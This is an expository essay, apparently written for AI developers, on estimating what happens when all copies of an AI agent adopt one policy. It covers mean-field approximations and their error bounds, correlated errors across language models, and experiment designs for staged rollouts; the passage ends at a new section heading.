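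The difficulty is that an agent's state includes all the text that affects what it does next. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) deals with this for the naming game, in which pairs of agents try to pick the same word. The state is the agent's memory, a list of the words it and its partners recently chose, and the equations track the fraction of agents with each possible memory. With two words and a memory of up to five rounds, there are 1,365 possible memories, few enough for a laptop to handle easily. With ten words there are more than ten billion, and an agent that reads web pages has far more possible states.

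One approach is to sort the agents into a few broad groups and track only the share in each. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) models agents that answer the same question and exchange information, and groups them as correct, uncertain or hallucinating (giving false answers). It uses data on real agents to estimate the rates at which they move between these groups. Under certain conditions, the shares settle at the same values regardless of where they started.

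#### A summary in words

*MF-LLM* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the distribution with a short written summary of what the population is doing. One language model writes the summary. A second model reads it, instead of everyone else's posts, along with one person's profile and writes what that person would do next. After a group of simulated people has acted, the first model updates the summary, and the cycle repeats.

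The researchers used the method to predict how users of Weibo, a Chinese social network, reacted to events such as rumors. They measured the gap between predicted and real reactions with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. With a small model given only the topic and each user's profile, the divergence was 0.97. Adding the summary lowered it to 0.65, and training both models on Weibo data lowered it to 0.51, 47% below the original figure. With GPT-4o-mini, showing each simulated user the most recent posts raised the divergence from 4.17 to 6.73, while the summary lowered it to 1.65.

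Mi and colleagues also report that removing the summary raises the divergence by 118%, but that comparison removes the extra training too. When neither version has the extra training, removing the summary still raises the divergence from 0.62 to 1.05, or about 71%.

GPT-4o-mini did worse than a much smaller model because its simulated users all reacted in nearly the same way. That similarity is a flaw when simulating people, but a developer should keep it when the simulated agents stand for copies of one model. The method also needs a language model to write every action, so simulating more copies takes more compute. Small errors in early steps can build up over a long simulation.

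#### How strongly copies follow the majority

In De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, the population's influence comes down to one number. Each agent holds one of two opinions, with no reason to prefer either. At each step, one random agent reads a list of everyone else's opinions and chooses again. Let m be the share holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. For nearly all the models tested, the chance of choosing the first opinion was close to

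P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The *majority force* β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at a very high β it always joins the majority. The formula also describes the atoms in a mean-field model of a magnet.

If every agent chose again at once, the average value of m at the next step would be tanh(βm). Suppose 55% of agents hold the first opinion, so m = 0.1. With β = 2, that share grows to 60%, then 69%, then 82%, and settles near 98%. With β = 0.5, the majority shrinks until the population is evenly split. The outcome changes at β = 1, so a small change in how one copy responds can determine whether the whole population becomes split or nearly unanimous.

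Complete agreement takes a stronger majority force β, about half the natural logarithm of N (roughly 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000), because a few agents may otherwise keep switching away. For most models, β also falls as the group grows, so above a critical size agreement becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the required value at 1,000 agents, the largest group they examined.

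The limit may not apply to newer models. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the measurements with six models but used β = 1 as the threshold, so the group sizes aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 reliably followed even small majorities at every group size tested, which implies no critical size. GPT-4o's majority force fell in larger groups, but not when the prompt gave the number of agents on each side. Itkin concludes that the limit comes from reading a long list. But GPT-4o could identify the majority in a long list when that was the only question, so the difficulty may lie in counting and choosing at the same time.

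The form in which copies see the population's choices also affects what they do. If a dashboard shows how many copies have chosen each of two servers, millions of them might settle on the same one, even if they would have split evenly after reading a long list of individual choices.

#### Replacing the language model with a formula

Itkin also uses such measurements to make large simulations cheap. Itkin collects a few hundred to a few thousand decisions from a language model, fits a formula with two to twelve parameters to them, and uses the formula to simulate any number of agents. The main test case was EconAgent, a simulated economy in which a language model decides for each household whether to work and how much to spend. Collecting 6,000 decisions from a DeepSeek model cost $0.67.

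In the original EconAgent, unemployment and wage inflation had a correlation of −0.62. Itkin's formula gave −0.67 when DeepSeek had reasoned before each decision, although the fitting procedure never used the target correlation. Without reasoning, the formula gave −0.43, or about zero when the prompt described inflation more dramatically. A formula fitted to one prompt may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same model.

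EconAgent also reproduced a well-known link between unemployment and economic output, with a correlation of −0.92. But Itkin found a correlation of −0.998 when every household decided whether to work by flipping a coin. The link followed from how the simulation computes output, so reproducing it was not evidence about the agents. Before treating a realistic aggregate result as evidence that the model is right, a developer can run the same check by replacing the agent with a random policy.

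#### Right at each step, wrong at the end

A mean-field model can also predict the next step well and still get the outcome wrong. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) measured how language-model agents revise their beliefs after hearing from others and compared real groups with a classical model in which agents average their neighbors' opinions. The classical model predicted single steps reasonably well but got the group's final opinion wrong.

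*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested another common assumption, that a population's misbehavior changes smoothly as incentives and controls change. None of the language-model populations tested behaved that way. The forward equation allows abrupt responses because P can contain jumps, such as at the point where the invented service runs out of capacity. But a developer who measures the effect of a small policy change can't assume that a change ten times as large will have ten times the effect. It is safer to measure the agent's responses across the whole range of distributions that universal adoption could produce, and to compare the model's final distribution with a few full simulations.

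## How wrong a mean-field estimate can be

A mean-field model describes an infinite population, so its estimate for N real instances always contains some error. Under favorable conditions, this error is small and shrinks predictably as N grows. It shrinks very slowly or not at all under other conditions, some of which are likely when all the instances are copies of one AI agent.

### When the error shrinks as N grows

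If each of N instances independently sends a request with probability p, the share that do so is p on average, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). For p = 0.2, that is 4 percentage points with 100 instances and 0.4 with 10,000. The error is proportional to 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of instances halves it.

Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2023) explain in *Mean-Field Control based Approximation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* why the same rate holds when instances move between states. The share of instances in a state is the average of N numbers, one per instance, each 1 if the instance is in that state and 0 otherwise. Given the distribution one step earlier, these numbers are independent, so their average stays within roughly 1/√N of its expected value. This error affects the next step, but adds only a small error there if the system responds smoothly to the distribution.

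The argument needs three assumptions. First, the instances are interchangeable, meaning that they have the same policy and face the same rules. Second, each instance affects the others only through the population distribution μ, to which it contributes a share of 1/N. Third, rewards and transition probabilities are Lipschitz continuous in μ, meaning that a small change in μ changes them by at most a fixed multiple of that change. If the policy also depends on μ, it must be Lipschitz continuous in μ too.

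Under similar assumptions, Yardim and colleagues bound the error in the average reward when all N agents follow the same fixed policy. A developer needs this average reward to estimate the effect of universal adoption. For a given horizon, the error also shrinks as 1/√N.

### Thresholds

In the previous section's example, the service can answer 25% of instances per step. If each instance sends a request with probability 0.2, the mean-field model predicts that 20% send one at every step, so the service is never overloaded. In a finite population, the share sometimes exceeds 25% by chance. The table gives the probability of this for a single round of new requests, starting with all instances free.

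| Instances | Chance of overload at p = 0.2 | Chance of overload at p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 48% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 49% |

How much a 9% chance of overload matters depends on what an overload does. In the example, the extra requests only have to wait. With 100 instances, about 1% of first-round requests wait, so the mean-field answer is close. If an overload crashed the service for everyone, the service would fail about once in 11 such rounds, but the mean-field answer would still be that it never fails. A crash also violates the smoothness assumption, because one extra request can change the outcome completely.

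The right-hand column shows a worse problem. The best policy in the mean-field model, p = 0.25, leaves no margin for random variation, so a real population exceeds the limit in almost half of such rounds, however large it is. Optimizing a mean-field model tends to produce policies like this because leaving a margin earns no reward in the model. To keep the chance of overload at about one in a thousand, p would have to be about 0.14 with 100 instances and 0.237 with 10,000.

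### Errors that grow over time

Each step adds a little random error, and the dynamics then shrink or enlarge the errors from earlier steps. Let L be the largest factor by which one step of the forward equation can stretch the difference between two distributions. To measure a difference, add up the absolute gaps between the two shares in every state. Yardim and colleagues prove that after h steps the average difference between the real and the mean-field distribution is at most

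(1 + L + L² + … + L^h) × 1.25 × S/√N,

where S is the number of states. If L is below 1, the sum in brackets stays below 1/(1 − L) however long the run lasts. If L is above 1, the bound grows like L^h/√N.

The invented service is the favorable case. At p = 0.2, L is 0.8, because at least a fifth of any excess in the waiting line disappears at each step. The sum in brackets therefore never exceeds 5. But with L = 2, two states and a million instances, the bound passes 2 after nine steps. It is uninformative from then on, because two distributions can't differ by more than 2.

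#### A population that cannot stay balanced

A useless bound doesn't prove that the error is large. Yardim and colleagues therefore constructed an example in which it does become large, although the agents are interchangeable and the dynamics are smooth. The agents start on the left or the right with equal probability. Four further states record which side an agent came from and which of two actions it took, making six states in total. After every two steps, each agent is placed on a side again, and its chance of going left depends on the share x of agents who were on the left:

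chance of going left = ½ + 8 × (x − ½),

cut off at 0 and 1. If exactly half the agents are on the left, the chance is one half, so in the mean-field model the population stays evenly divided forever.

A real population almost never starts exactly even. With 10,000 agents, a typical starting share is 50.5%. The formula turns this into 54%, then 82%, then 100%, after which nobody ever goes right again. With a million agents, a typical starting share is 50.05%, and the shares that follow are about 50.4%, 53.2%, 75.6% and 100%. A hundred times as many agents delays the collapse by only about one step.

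Yardim and colleagues prove that the average time to collapse is at most 23 + (5/9) log₅ N pairs of steps, or about 28 pairs for a million agents. They also prove that after m pairs of steps, the average difference from the mean-field distribution is at least

0.09 × min(5^m/√N, 1).

For a million agents, 5^m/√N exceeds 1 after five pairs of steps. The agents' actions don't affect which side they go to, so both results hold for every policy.

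Suppose the two sides are servers that can each handle 60% of the agents. In the mean-field model neither server is ever overloaded, while in practice all the agents end up on one of them. Comparing averages would not reveal the mistake, because the agents end up on the left as often as on the right, so the average share on the left over many runs is still 50%. A developer who checks a mean-field model against simulations should therefore also look at individual runs.

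Language-model agents can behave in the same way. De Marzo and colleagues fitted a formula to agents' choices between two opinions. Under this formula, each round in which everyone chooses again multiplies a small majority's lead by about β, the majority force. With β = 2 and 10,000 agents, a typical starting lead of one percentage point grows until about 96% of agents agree after eight rounds. A mean-field forecast that starts from an even split predicts that the split will last forever. Once nearly everyone agrees, small differences shrink under the same formula, so the forecast becomes reliable again.

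#### The long run of a fixed policy

Instead of applying the forward equation step by step, a developer could look directly for a long-run distribution, meaning one that the equation leaves unchanged. Yardim and colleagues prove that finding even an approximate one, for a single fixed policy, is PPAD-complete.

PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. In the standard example, a searcher knows one end of one path in a huge collection of separate paths and has to find another end. Another end must exist, but following the path to it could take an astronomical number of steps. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in the class and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class, including finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game. Computer scientists conjectured that no such fast method exists.

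The proof translates a kind of circuit into a population. Each of the circuit's gates, which add or compare numbers, becomes a state, and the share of agents in that state represents the gate's output. The proof sets the transition probabilities so that the population is stable only if every gate's output fits its inputs. A fast way to find a stable distribution would therefore also be a fast way to solve the circuit, a problem already known to be PPAD-complete.

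The result is about how, in the worst case, the difficulty grows with the number of states. The service has only two states, so its long-run distribution is easy to find. If L is below 1, repeating the forward equation always leads to the only stable distribution. Without such a property, the repetition may never settle, and the developer should report the distribution at a stated horizon. A stable distribution may also be irrelevant in practice, as the even split is in the six-state example.

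#### Results about equilibria

Other theorems in the same paper concern equilibria, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Mguni, Jennings and Munoz de Cote (2018), in *Decentralised Learning in Systems with Many, Many Strategic Agents*, had shown that an equilibrium of the mean-field game is nearly an equilibrium among N agents, with an error of order 1/√N, if the agents are interchangeable and don't directly affect one another's movements. Yardim and colleagues show that the error can grow exponentially with the horizon H when agents do affect one another's movements. In their example, unless N is at least of order 2^H, an agent can gain an amount proportional to H by abandoning the mean-field equilibrium. Finding an equilibrium can also be PPAD-complete in a game of only two steps, even if the population has no effect on anyone's transitions.

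The results on growing errors and long-run distributions are objections to a mean-field estimate of what happens if every copy adopts the same policy, but the theorems about equilibria are not, because a developer who sets every copy's policy doesn't need an equilibrium.

### Copies that act together

Everything so far assumed that, given the current distribution, each instance's next move is independent of the others'. Copies of one model may all react to the same event or make the same mistake. If each instance's action has variance σ², and the average correlation between two instances is ρ, the variance of the population average is

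σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

The second term disappears as N grows, but the first doesn't. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives an equivalent formula for yes-or-no outcomes, for which σ² = p(1 − p). With p = 0.2, σ² is 0.16, and the share of instances that send a request has these standard deviations:

| Instances | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
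|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.056 | 0.132 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.040 | 0.127 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0004 | 0.040 | 0.126 |

The service's average demand is 0.05 below its limit. With ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation of demand is about 0.13, more than twice that margin, and adding instances barely changes it. *Odds Law* (2026) expresses this as an effective number of independent members, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), which never exceeds 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.1, a population of any size therefore varies at least as much as ten independent instances would. The margin would cover three standard deviations in a large population only if ρ were below about 0.0017.

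The correlation alone doesn't determine how often the service fails. Suppose the probability of sending a request varies from step to step, following a beta distribution (a smooth, bell-like curve) with an average of 0.2 and ρ = 0.1. In a very large population, demand then exceeds the 25% limit in about 30% of steps. Now suppose the copies usually decide independently but, in one step out of ten, all follow a single shared random draw. The average and ρ are the same as before, but demand exceeds the limit in only 2% of steps, and in those steps every copy sends a request at once. To know which case applies, a developer has to find out what causes the correlation.

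### How strongly language models' errors are correlated

The most direct measurements come from running one agent repeatedly on the same task. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents up to 64 times per question and calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in success due to differences between questions. This is also the correlation between two runs on the same question, so it can serve as ρ when every copy has the same task. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on a test of finding and combining documents.

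The more capable agent was also more consistent. On GAIA's hardest questions, an agent based on GPT-4o succeeded 6.6% of the time with a correlation of 0.30, while one based on GPT-5 succeeded 44.2% of the time with a correlation of 0.63. If this trend continues, copies of better models will make fewer mistakes but be more likely to make them together.

Copies with different users mostly have different tasks, which lowers ρ. If tasks are otherwise unrelated, ρ is roughly the correlation on a shared task multiplied by the chance that two copies have the same one. With a correlation of 0.6 and a 1% chance, ρ is 0.006. That still gives a standard deviation of about 0.03 at p = 0.2, however many copies there are. This assumes that decisions to send a request are as correlated as success on a test question, which none of these studies measured.

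Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 yes-or-no judgments from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. They estimated the correlation between hidden scores that the models are assumed to turn into votes. For repeated runs of the same model, this latent correlation had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. For openly available models from different families, it averaged just under 0.6. The votes are less correlated than the scores, so these figures can't be used directly in the variance formula. When yes and no are equally likely, for example, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.41 between votes.

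Li and Hai's model also gives the chance that most of a very large population is wrong at once. If each member is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, 20% are wrong on every question and the majority is always right. With a latent correlation of 0.84, the majority is wrong on about 18% of questions, almost as often as a single member. With correlations typical of models from different families, the majority is wrong on between 4% and 18% of questions.

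#### Whether different models help

Even when the agents that send requests to a service are built on different models, their errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices would match one third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

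In the same study, Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen model. With 20 employers, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews if the rankings were independent, but about 20% got none in the simulation.

Later measurements also found that models make correlated errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

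I found one result in the other direction worth weighing, but it is weak.

 

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) paired two unrelated models. If their failures were independent, both would be expected to fail in about three runs, but this never happened. Each model's failures came from only a few of the seven substances tested, so the lack of overlap could easily be luck.

Varying the prompts or the models does not eliminate the correlation. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tested whether giving copies of one model different reasoning strategies would make their errors on competition mathematics less alike, and reports that the approach failed. Choosing different models worked better in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026), which measured how different two models' writing is by how poorly a compression program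 can use one text to shorten the other. Among 38 models, the most different pairs had about half as much shared failure, after correction for chance, as the most similar pairs (0.086 compared with 0.167). Even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would explain.

### Repairs and their costs

#### Common noise

The best way to handle correlation is to model its cause. *Common noise* is any random influence on all instances at once, such as a news alert or an outage of a search tool they all use. Carmona and Laurière note that common noise can keep even an infinite population correlated, so no single path of the distribution describes what will happen. The developer draws a random sequence of common events, applies the forward equation along it, and repeats this for many sequences.

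Mondal and colleagues prove that this restores the 1/√N rate. In their model, each agent has its own local state, and all agents share a global state. Local states are correlated overall, but they are independent once the current global state, distribution and actions are known. The remaining error is of order (√X + √U)/√N, where X is the number of local states and U the number of actions, and it doesn't depend on how many values the global state can take.

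Suppose a news alert raises p to 0.75 in one step out of 20, and p is 0.171 otherwise. The average is still 0.2 and ρ is about 0.1. A mean-field model that uses only the average predicts no overload. But after an alert, 75% of instances need an answer, and the service can answer only 25%. The share needing an answer then falls to about 59%, 45%, 34% and 24% over the next four steps, so one alert overloads the service for four steps in a row, starting with the alert. Overall, the service is overloaded in nearly one step in five.

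This repair takes more computation because the developer needs many sequences. It also requires a probability for each shared influence. A developer can estimate that probability for news alerts and outages, but not for an undiscovered flaw in the model.

#### Several types of agent

If instances differ, for example because some serve businesses and others serve private users, the developer can group them by type and track a separate distribution for each group. In *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, Cont and Hu (2025) separate the error caused by the limited size of each group from the error caused by differences within groups. Using more groups reduces the differences within each one but leaves fewer members to average over. For very large populations, they show that choosing the groups is closely related to K-means clustering, a standard method for sorting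 data points into similar groups.

The theorem bounds how much agents could gain by deviating. It doesn't directly bound the error in a forecast for a fixed policy, but such forecasts involve the same trade-off. With 10,000 independent instances and p = 0.2, the share sending requests has a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points in a group of 2,500 and 4 points in a group of 100. Across all instances, it is 0.4 points regardless of group size. Small groups are therefore a problem mainly when each has its own limit, such as a separate server. Each additional type also needs its own data on how its members behave.

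#### Networks

Instances may also interact only with certain others, for example by exchanging messages with a fixed set of partners. A *graphon* describes a very large network by a function that gives the connection strength between any two positions in it. In this model, each instance responds to a weighted average over the instances it is connected to, not over the whole population. Cont and Hu explain that dividing a graphon into blocks leads back to a model with several types, but that the graphon has to be specified in advance. The developer therefore needs to know which instances interact with each other.

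Standard graphons also suit dense networks, in which each instance has very many connections. If an instance has only five partners and each sends a request with probability 0.2, the share of partners sending a request has a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. This variation doesn't shrink as the whole network grows, so replacing the five partners with an average loses most of what the instance encounters.

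#### Simulating a sample

A developer can also simulate some of the instances and treat them as representative. With a sample of 1,000, an estimate of a 20% share has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, whether there are ten thousand instances in total or ten million. This is accurate enough for many averages, and simulating copies of the real model can reveal responses that the equations left out.

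However, as with the scaled-down query service earlier, random variation is larger in the sample than in the whole population, which can cause false alarms. The developer can avoid them by using the sample to estimate how instances respond and then calculating the variation for the actual N.

### When to simulate the agents directly

If there are only a few hundred instances, the developer can usually simulate all of them and avoid the approximation. For larger populations, the developer can first calculate the standard deviation from the variance formula for a range of plausible values of ρ, and compare it with the distance to the nearest harm threshold. If that distance is less than about three standard deviations, a single mean-field path is not enough, and the developer needs to estimate the probability of crossing the threshold.

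A developer can test whether errors will grow by running the forward equation twice from slightly different starting distributions, such as 50% and 51% on one side, which takes very little compute. If the difference grows, small random errors will probably grow too, and direct simulation is safer. The test should start from several points along the predicted path, because a system can be unstable in one place and stable in another. Direct simulation is also safer when each instance depends on only a few others.

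Direct simulation includes the mistakes that copies of a model have in common, without anyone having to list them, if each simulated copy calls the actual language model and the copies share the inputs that deployed copies would share. Replacing the model with a short program that uses independent random numbers removes those shared mistakes, and the simulation may then agree perfectly with a mean-field estimate that is wrong for the same reason.

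When a full-size simulation would take too much compute, smaller simulations at several sizes still help, provided that capacity grows in proportion to the number of instances, N. If the instances are independent and the dynamics are stable, the typical difference between a single run and the mean-field path should fall by a factor of about 3.2 for each tenfold increase in N. If the difference levels off instead, the cause is probably a shared influence or an unstable balance, and a larger deployment won't by itself make the estimate reliable.

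## Learning the effect of full adoption from staged deployments

Companies usually release a new version of an AI agent to a small share of users first, watch for problems, and expand in stages. During the rollout, only some instances follow the new policy, so the developer gets real data on partial adoption. The developer can use this data to check a simulator or, in favorable cases, to replace it.

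Simulators need to be checked against real deployments. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) found that customers simulated by language models reacted more strongly to changes than real customers did. A developer can run the simulator with 5% or 20% adopters, compare the result with the deployment at that stage, and correct the simulator before running it with 100%. Passing this check doesn't prove that the simulator will be right about full adoption. According to *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), past data can show that simulated people are bad stand-ins for real ones, but can't confirm that they are good stand-ins when the change is truly new.

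### The global treatment effect

The *global treatment effect* is the average outcome if everyone receives a change, minus the average outcome if nobody does. In the notation of Munro, Wager and Xu (2021), in *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, slightly simplified, it is

τ_GTE = (1/N) Σ [Y_i(all) − Y_i(none)],

where Y_i(all) is the outcome for party i when all N parties receive the change, and Y_i(none) is the outcome when none of them does.

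Universalization makes the same comparison. The change is a new policy, the outcome is each instance's reward, and in the baseline world every instance keeps the old policy. The global treatment effect is then the effect of "all adopt π" that a full simulation estimates, expressed per instance. It leaves out people who share the resource but can't adopt the policy, such as a database's human readers. *Estimating Total Effects in Bipartite Experiments with Spillovers and Partial Eligibility* (2025) therefore defines a second effect for those who can't receive the change, and a developer should estimate both.

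Companies normally test a change with an *A/B test*, in which they give it to a random share of users and compare those users' average outcome with everyone else's. The difference equals the global treatment effect only if nobody's outcome depends on who else received the change. Statisticians call such dependence *interference*.

The invented service from the mean-field example, which can answer 25% of instances per step, shows what interference can do. As before, a free instance sends a request with probability 0.2 under the old policy and 0.4 under the new one, gains 1 from an answer and loses 0.2 for each failed attempt. In the long run, the average rewards per step are as follows:

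| Instances using the new policy | Attempts that fail | Reward of adopters | Reward of non-adopters | Average of all instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | – | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 10% | 0% | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.220 |
| 25% | 0% | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| 50% | 38% | 0.283 | 0.157 | 0.220 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.175 | – | 0.175 |

An A/B test on half the instances gives 0.283 for adopters and 0.157 for the rest, an estimated gain of 0.126. The global treatment effect is a loss of 0.025, from 0.200 with no adoption to 0.175 with full adoption. The test gets the sign wrong because adopters take answers that the other instances would have received, so the control group does worse than it would if no instance had adopted. Running the test for longer makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

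The error grows as the shared resource fills up. Farias, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Markovian Interference in Experiments*, work this out for a single rental unit and a small change that makes customers more likely to rent it. Each new tenant keeps out later customers, including those who never saw the change. Their formula implies that an A/B test would estimate about twice the true effect if the unit is occupied half the time, and about five times if it is occupied 80% of the time.

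### Giving the policy to whole clusters

One remedy is to divide the population into clusters that hardly affect each other, then give the new policy to every member of some clusters and to none in the others. For an agent that books dental appointments, a cluster could be a city, because few patients travel to another city for a check-up. Each city that gets the policy is then a small-scale example of full adoption.

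Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, measured how much cluster randomization reduces bias in an Airbnb experiment that raised fees for hosts. When only some listings become less attractive, guests can book others, so an A/B test exaggerates how many bookings would be lost if the fee rose for every host. The researchers grouped the listings into clusters. In a quarter of the clusters they assigned the fee listing by listing, and in the rest they gave every listing in a cluster the same fee. The estimated loss was 0.345 bookings per listing with listing-by-listing assignment. Clustering lowered that estimate by 19.76%, to about 0.28. The full error may be larger, since guests also compare listings from different clusters.

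Randomizing by cluster greatly reduces statistical precision. *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (Wager and Xu, 2019) gives the example of a platform with 200 million customers in 100 countries. If the platform randomizes by country, its sample size is only 100. When all instances use one worldwide service, such as Wikidata's query service, there is only one cluster.

### Switching everyone on and off

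With one cluster, the developer can still randomize over time. In a *switchback experiment*, the whole system runs the new policy in some periods and the old policy in others, and the developer compares the periods. Adopters can't take anything from non-adopters because the two are never present at the same time.

However, effects can carry over from one period to the next. Suppose the invented service alternates between five steps of the new policy and five steps of the old one. After each switch back to the old policy, unanswered requests keep the service overloaded for three more steps. On average, 51% of attempts fail under the new policy and 20% under the old one, a difference of 31 percentage points. The true long-run difference is 60 points. If the developer discards the first three steps after every switch, the averages are 57% and 0%, a difference of 57 points.

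This works only if the developer knows roughly how long the carryover lasts. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) bases its test on the assumption that carryover ends within a set number of periods. Holtz and colleagues consider switchbacks a poor fit for Airbnb, where guests often return to the site over days or weeks before booking. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024), a study based on ride-sharing data, identifies simultaneous changes as another source of error. For example, two AI companies that tested new agents on the same public service in the same week would distort each other's results.

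A switchback is also the wrong design when the damage is permanent. In the lake example, five boats following the harmful policy empty the lake in their second month, leaving no fish for the comparison period.

### Small changes and a model of the rest

Wager and Xu estimate the effect of a change for everyone without making it for everyone. In their main example, a platform wants to know how many more freelancers would work if it paid more per job. A freelancer who alone gets a raise becomes keener to work. If everyone gets one, more freelancers work, each of them gets fewer jobs, and part of the incentive disappears. Their method has three steps:

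1. Raise or lower each freelancer's pay by the same small amount, with equal odds. The raises and cuts nearly cancel out, so the total number of people working barely changes.
2. Compare the two groups. The difference gives Δ, the response of a freelancer to higher pay while the rest of the market stays the same.
3. Use a mean-field model of the market to convert Δ into the response when everyone's pay rises:

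response to a raise for all = Δ / (1 + A × B).

A is the percentage by which participation would rise if pay rose by 1% and the number of jobs per freelancer stayed the same. B is the percentage by which jobs per freelancer fall when 1% more freelancers work. Suppose pay is $20, half of all freelancers work, and an extra dollar for one freelancer raises that person's chance of working by 2 percentage points. Then A is 20 × 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.8. If B is 0.75, a raise for everyone increases participation by 2 / (1 + 0.8 × 0.75) = 1.25 percentage points per dollar. If there is far more work than the freelancers can do, B is close to zero and the A/B test's estimate is about right.

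The two groups work on the same day, so rain or a holiday affects both equally. A platform that changed everyone's pay from one day to the next could mistake the effect of the weather for an effect of pay. More freelancers wouldn't help, because the weather affects all of them at once. However, the method only works if the platform already knows how jobs per freelancer depend on the number of freelancers. An AI developer could randomly give copies a request probability of 0.19 or 0.21, but would also need a model of how failures depend on total requests.

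Munro and colleagues study markets in which people affect each other through prices. They split the effect of a change into a direct part, which an A/B test measures, and an indirect part, which they estimate by adding small random price changes to the test. In a simulated freelance market, a reminder raises the share of active freelancers who take a second job from 30% to 70%. The direct effect on revenue is 0.227, but the extra supply lowers the market price, which has an indirect effect of −0.173. The total effect is 0.054, less than a quarter of what the A/B test measures.

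Adding the two parts gives the effect of expanding a rollout slightly, which only approximates the effect of expanding it to everyone. In the table above, the average reward rises when adoption goes from 10% to 11% but falls when it goes from 10% to 100%.

### Crediting each action with what follows

Farias and colleagues correct the results of an ordinary A/B test with their *differences-in-Qs* estimator. It credits each action with all the reward that follows, including reward that other users gain or lose, instead of only the reward the action earns immediately.

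Farias, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for Interference in Experiments*, illustrate this with an example from Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. Suppose a viewer has 30 minutes and would watch an ordinary video for 15 minutes or an improved one for 20. Every session then consists of two videos and lasts 30 minutes, so the improvement doesn't change total viewing time. But in an A/B test, viewers spend an average of 2.5 minutes longer on improved videos than on ordinary ones, because an improved first video leaves less time for the second. The corrected estimator counts, for each video, all the viewing from its start to the end of the session. This is always 30 minutes for the first video and depends only on what came before for the second, so the estimated effect is zero.

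In realistic experiments on a simulator of Douyin's system, the ordinary test's error was at least nine times the true effect. The correction had a mean squared error 99% lower than the best existing alternative. The 2022 paper tested three changes to the rules for assigning drivers on a simulator of ride-hailing in Manhattan. The true effects were 0.5%, −0.9% and −4.6%, and only the corrected estimator got all three signs right. *Experimentation for Different Scheduling Policies on Queues* (2026) applies the same correction to waiting lines, which more closely resemble agents that share a server.

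The guarantee is for small policy changes. If the new policy changes the probabilities of the system's next state by at most δ, the A/B test's error is proportional to δ and the corrected estimator's error is proportional to δ². A policy that doubles the number of requests per copy is a large change, so the guarantee is weak there.

### Learning from the stages

*Causal message passing* uses the changes in the share of adopters during a staged rollout. The developer records the outcomes in each period and fits a rule that predicts the next period's outcomes from the current ones and the share of adopters. The developer then applies the rule repeatedly with 100% adopters, and again with 0%, to estimate the global treatment effect without needing to know who affects whom.

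*Validating Causal Message Passing Against Network-Aware Methods on Real Experiments* (Tan, Shirani and colleagues, 2026) applied this to two field experiments on a service platform, with about 7,000 and 4,000 participants. On every metric, the estimates had the same sign as those from a method that uses data on who interacts with whom. That method had reversed the sign of the main result in one experiment. The agreement is encouraging, but the benchmark was itself an estimate, not a measurement of full deployment.

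Developers may also release an agent country by country instead of at random. *Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers* (2026) studies the staggered rollout of US community health centers. It compares counties that had a center with counties that never got one and lay outside a 75-mile radius. It finds that the centers reduced mortality, and that centers elsewhere detectably affected counties that had their own. If an agent works over the internet, there may be no place far enough away to serve as a comparison.

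### Harm that begins above a threshold

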